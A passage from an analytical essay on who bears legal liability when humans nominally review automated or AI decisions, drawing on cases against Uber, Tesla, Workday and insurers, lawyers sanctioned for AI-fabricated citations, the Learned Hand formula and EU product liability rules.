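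Cigna says that a doctor who uses its system has made the decision, and the judge could reject that argument by reading the plan. UnitedHealth, by contrast, says that its physicians examine each case without relying on the program. If the evidence supports this, UnitedHealth will have kept its promise, and its human reviewers will have protected it by actually reviewing the cases.

### A safety driver in Arizona and a car owner in Florida

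On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to be watching the car but had been looking at a phone. A year later, Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed the case, announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Another prosecutor's office then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation.

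The National Transportation Safety Board spread the responsibility more widely. It found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and that Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid braking for false alarms. The car alerted Vasquez only 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg. Uber had also cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and managers seldom looked at the recordings that would have shown drivers using their phones.

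Vasquez is still an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and they named Vasquez's distraction as its probable cause. Vasquez could see the road and had the authority to brake. But people struggle to stay attentive while a machine drives well for hours, and the investigators criticised Uber for doing too little about that known problem. The criminal case addressed Vasquez's failure but not Uber's.

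Vasquez's presence does not necessarily explain why Uber was not prosecuted. Polk's letter gave no detailed reasons, and prosecutors find it easier to prove that one person was watching a video than that a company had the state of mind a crime requires. Having a driver in the car also did not spare Uber from paying Herzberg's husband and daughter, with whom it reached a settlement within two weeks of her death. Because of the settlement, no civil jury divided the blame between Uber and its employee.

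A civil jury decided Benavides v. Tesla, which arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

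Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. Its manual told drivers to stay attentive, and McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that its marketing, including the name, encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

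> Tesla's share of compensation: 33% × $129 million = about $43 million
>
> Punitive damages against Tesla: $200 million
>
> Total: about $243 million

The driver's role therefore spared Tesla the other $86 million or so of compensation, which corresponds to McGee's share of the fault. It did not reduce the punitive damages, which juries award to punish a defendant's own conduct and which made up more than four-fifths of what Tesla was ordered to pay. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal, so a higher court could still change the result.

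The two outcomes are consistent, because a civil jury can assign a company a percentage of the fault, while a prosecutor can only decide whether to charge it. Only Tesla had to defend its conduct before a jury, even though the reason to hold Uber responsible seems stronger. Vasquez was doing a job that Uber had designed, supervised and paid for, while Tesla's driver was a customer.

The Florida verdict also limits how far a company can protect itself by telling a human to supervise. Tesla's manual gave that instruction clearly enough, but the jury evidently thought the company still had to account for how people would really behave with a system called Autopilot. A software vendor whose contract says that "a qualified person must verify every output" could face the same argument if it advertises the product as a way to employ fewer qualified people.

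### A vendor that says its customers are in control

Workday sells software that large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer turned him down. He sued Workday for discrimination. Workday says it doesn't make hiring decisions, because its customers set the criteria and control whom they hire.

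In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let most of Mobley's case against Workday proceed. Employers can't escape discrimination law by giving a task to an outside agent, and an agent that does the task can itself be liable. Lin held that, on Mobley's account, Workday was such an agent because its software was "participating in the decision-making process" when it recommended some candidates and rejected others. His complaint described a rejection that arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. That timing suggests an automatic rejection, although a recruiter could have reviewed the application that quickly.

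Lin was concerned about the same kind of gap as the European judges in the case of credit agency SCHUFA. If the employer says the software did the screening and the vendor says the employer made the decision, the applicant may have nobody to sue. In both cases the judges looked at what the software contributed to the result, so a contract naming the customer as the decision-maker could not settle the matter by itself.

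In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary permission for applicants over 40 to join the case. Workday had objected that its customers use the software in different ways, and some may ignore its recommendations. The objection is reasonable, and Workday may be able to show that its customers reviewed candidates more carefully than the hiring manager in the British regulator's case study, who only glanced at low-scoring candidates before rejecting them. Neither of Lin's preliminary rulings found that the software had discriminated against anyone.

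### Why a lawyer's signature works better

Courts have readily held lawyers responsible for filing documents with citations invented by AI. In the United States, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each filing. By signing, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. A judge can penalise a lawyer who signs without making that inquiry.

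The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for research and got citations to court decisions that did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without checking them. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but wrote that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" to ensure their filings are accurate.

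In a Wyoming case against Walmart, eight of the nine decisions cited in a motion were fictitious. In February 2025 the judge fined the lawyer who had drafted the motion with an AI tool $3,000, and fined two others $1,000 each for letting their names go on it without reading it. It was no defence that somebody else wrote the document or that an AI tool made the mistake, because each signature was a separate promise that the signer had checked it.

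Rule 11's signature requirement provides most of what statements about human review lack. It identifies the reviewer by name before anything goes wrong. The reviewer is licensed to practise law, knows the duty and the possible penalty, can refuse to sign, and can look up any decision in a few minutes. Rule 11 doesn't set a minimum time, but a "reasonable" inquiry has to be long enough to find out whether a cited case exists.

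Under Rule 11, a law firm normally shares responsibility for a violation by one of its lawyers, so the lawyer's signature doesn't protect the firm. If the rule punished only the person who signed, a firm could give its most junior lawyer 100 filings a day to sign and let that person take the consequences. Holding the firm responsible too gives its partners a reason to allow enough time for checking.

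False citations still turn up in court filings, so naming the reviewer and threatening a penalty hasn't been enough to make every lawyer check. It does prevent arguments after a failure about whose job it was to check.

### Whether the reviewer soaks up the liability

The Harvard JOLT Digest article that calls human review a disguised single point of failure also uses the phrase "liability sponge". It argues that an organisation places a person who can't realistically catch errors at the end of an automated process, and that this person absorbs the legal responsibility that would otherwise reach the organisation or the developer. The liability sponge is a legal version of Elish's moral crumple zone. It reduces what someone else has to pay or risks in court, whereas public blame can fall on several people without any of them being penalised.

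How well blaming a human reviewer protects an organisation depends largely on who employs the reviewer. In American and English law, an employer generally has to compensate people whom its staff injure through carelessness at work. So if a bank employee wrongly confirms a freeze and the customer can sue for that carelessness, the customer can sue the bank. Announcing that "one of our analysts made a mistake" may satisfy a newspaper, but in that lawsuit it comes close to admitting the bank's liability. Organisations can shift blame more effectively to people they don't employ. Tesla could point to a customer, Workday points to the employers who buy its software, and the syndicator King Features pointed to a freelance writer.

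Criminal law is an exception, as the Tempe case shows, because prosecutors usually can't convict a company just by proving that one of its staff committed a crime of carelessness. Professional discipline is similar, in that a doctor who approves denials without reading the files may lose their medical licence, while the insurer doesn't need one to operate.

The reply to the sponge argument is that human review can be a form of reasonable care, and that a company which pays for good review ought to benefit from it in court. A claim for negligence succeeds only if the defendant failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes explain this with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

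> B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm, and L is the size of the loss. When a harm happens many times a year, the total expected harm replaces P × L.

Suppose the invented bank's software wrongly freezes 1,000 accounts a year, and each freeze costs the customer $400, for a total of $400,000. Experienced investigators would cost the bank $200,000 a year and prevent 80% of this harm, or $320,000. Under Hand's formula, the bank ought to hire them. If it does, and a customer is among the 20% they miss, the bank has a good argument that it took reasonable care.

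Now suppose the bank instead spends $30,000 on the contractor, who prevents 5% of the harm, worth $20,000. This makes financial sense for the bank only if the contractor serves some other purpose, such as reassuring regulators or taking the blame. A court that applied the formula would find the bank negligent despite its human reviewer, because the bank left out a precaution that was worth the money.

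The formula is a simplification, since nobody knows these figures precisely and juries don't calculate them. But it shows why evidence of how many errors a human reviewer catches could establish reasonable care, while merely having a human in the loop does not. The mock jurors who were more lenient towards a radiologist after an independent first look seem to have reasoned similarly. A company that has tested its reviewers with planted errors would have this evidence, although a poor result would help the other side.

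### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it less useful for manufacturers to blame a human reviewer when an AI system fails. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

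Suppose an AI tool fails to mark an obvious tumour because of a defect, and the hospital's radiologist also misses it. The directive does not let the manufacturer reduce its liability to the patient because of the radiologist's mistake, since the radiologist is a third party. National law may let the manufacturer recover some of the money from the hospital, but the patient doesn't have to wait for them to agree. In the Tesla case, by contrast, the compensation the company owed the bystanders was reduced by the driver's share of responsibility. A European court can still reduce the amount if the injured person was partly at fault.

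Warnings also give manufacturers limited protection under the directive. A court has to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and the preamble adds that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. An instruction to "verify all results independently" may therefore not protect a manufacturer that knows radiologists catch fewer cancers when its software misses them. The patient would still have to prove that the software was defective. A missed tumour wouldn't be enough by itself, since no such tool finds them all. In some circumstances, the court can presume a defect if the medical or technical evidence is too complex for the patient to prove one in the ordinary way.

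But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so a rejected job applicant or a bank customer with a frozen account would get nothing from it. It also applies mainly to manufacturers. A hospital or agency that merely uses an AI system, and gives its reviewer too little time, will still be judged under its country's ordinary law of fault.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people sue under those national laws. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of an agreement.

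People who wanted better protection against nominal reviewers lost less than it might seem. According to the proposal's preamble, there was no need to cover harm caused by a human's assessment when the AI system had only supplied information or advice, because a victim can trace such harm to a human act in the usual way. So the bank could have argued that its contractor made the decision on the software's advice, and a customer might then have lost the directive's help. Attributing a decision to a human in this way can also take it outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

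### Which words bound the speaker

Where an organisation publishes a claim of human review matters at least as much as what the claim says. UnitedHealth's sentence was in the documents that set out its members' coverage, and the Cigna plaintiffs say the requirement of a medical director was in the terms of their plans. Statements in such documents can support a lawsuit. Cigna's medical coverage policy could not support the claim for benefits, although the company relied on it every day. A spokesperson's comment to a newspaper is usually even further from a contract. Deloitte's assurances about its review fall in between, because it made them in letters to a client and a government department that were entitled to ask.

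People who sue for misrepresentation generally have to prove that they relied on the statement. If the bank tells a newspaper after the freeze that a professional reviews every alert, the customers whose accounts it froze can't say they opened them because of that statement, but customers who open an account the following week might. People who sue for breach of contract usually don't have to prove reliance, since the promise is part of what they paid for. This is one reason the sentence in UnitedHealth's documents is much more useful to its members than a similar one in an advertisement would be. Benavides and Angulo could sue Tesla because its product had injured them, even though they hadn't relied on anything it said. Tesla's marketing mattered as evidence of how drivers would use the product.

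Finally, a court needs words specific enough to compare with what happened. "Physicians make decisions" specifies who acts and what they do, so a judge can check whether physicians made the decisions. Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans always make final decisions about military strikes is nearly as specific, but it was not in a contract, and the families in Minab had not relied on it. "We take oversight seriously" would be too vague even if a company printed it in every policy.

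The insurers promised who would decide, but not how long that person would have or what they would have to read. Judge Drozd has indicated that pushing a button is not enough. If either case reaches trial, a court may have to decide how much more a patient can expect from the words "medical director" or "physician". The insurers could have avoided this question by answering it in the policy.
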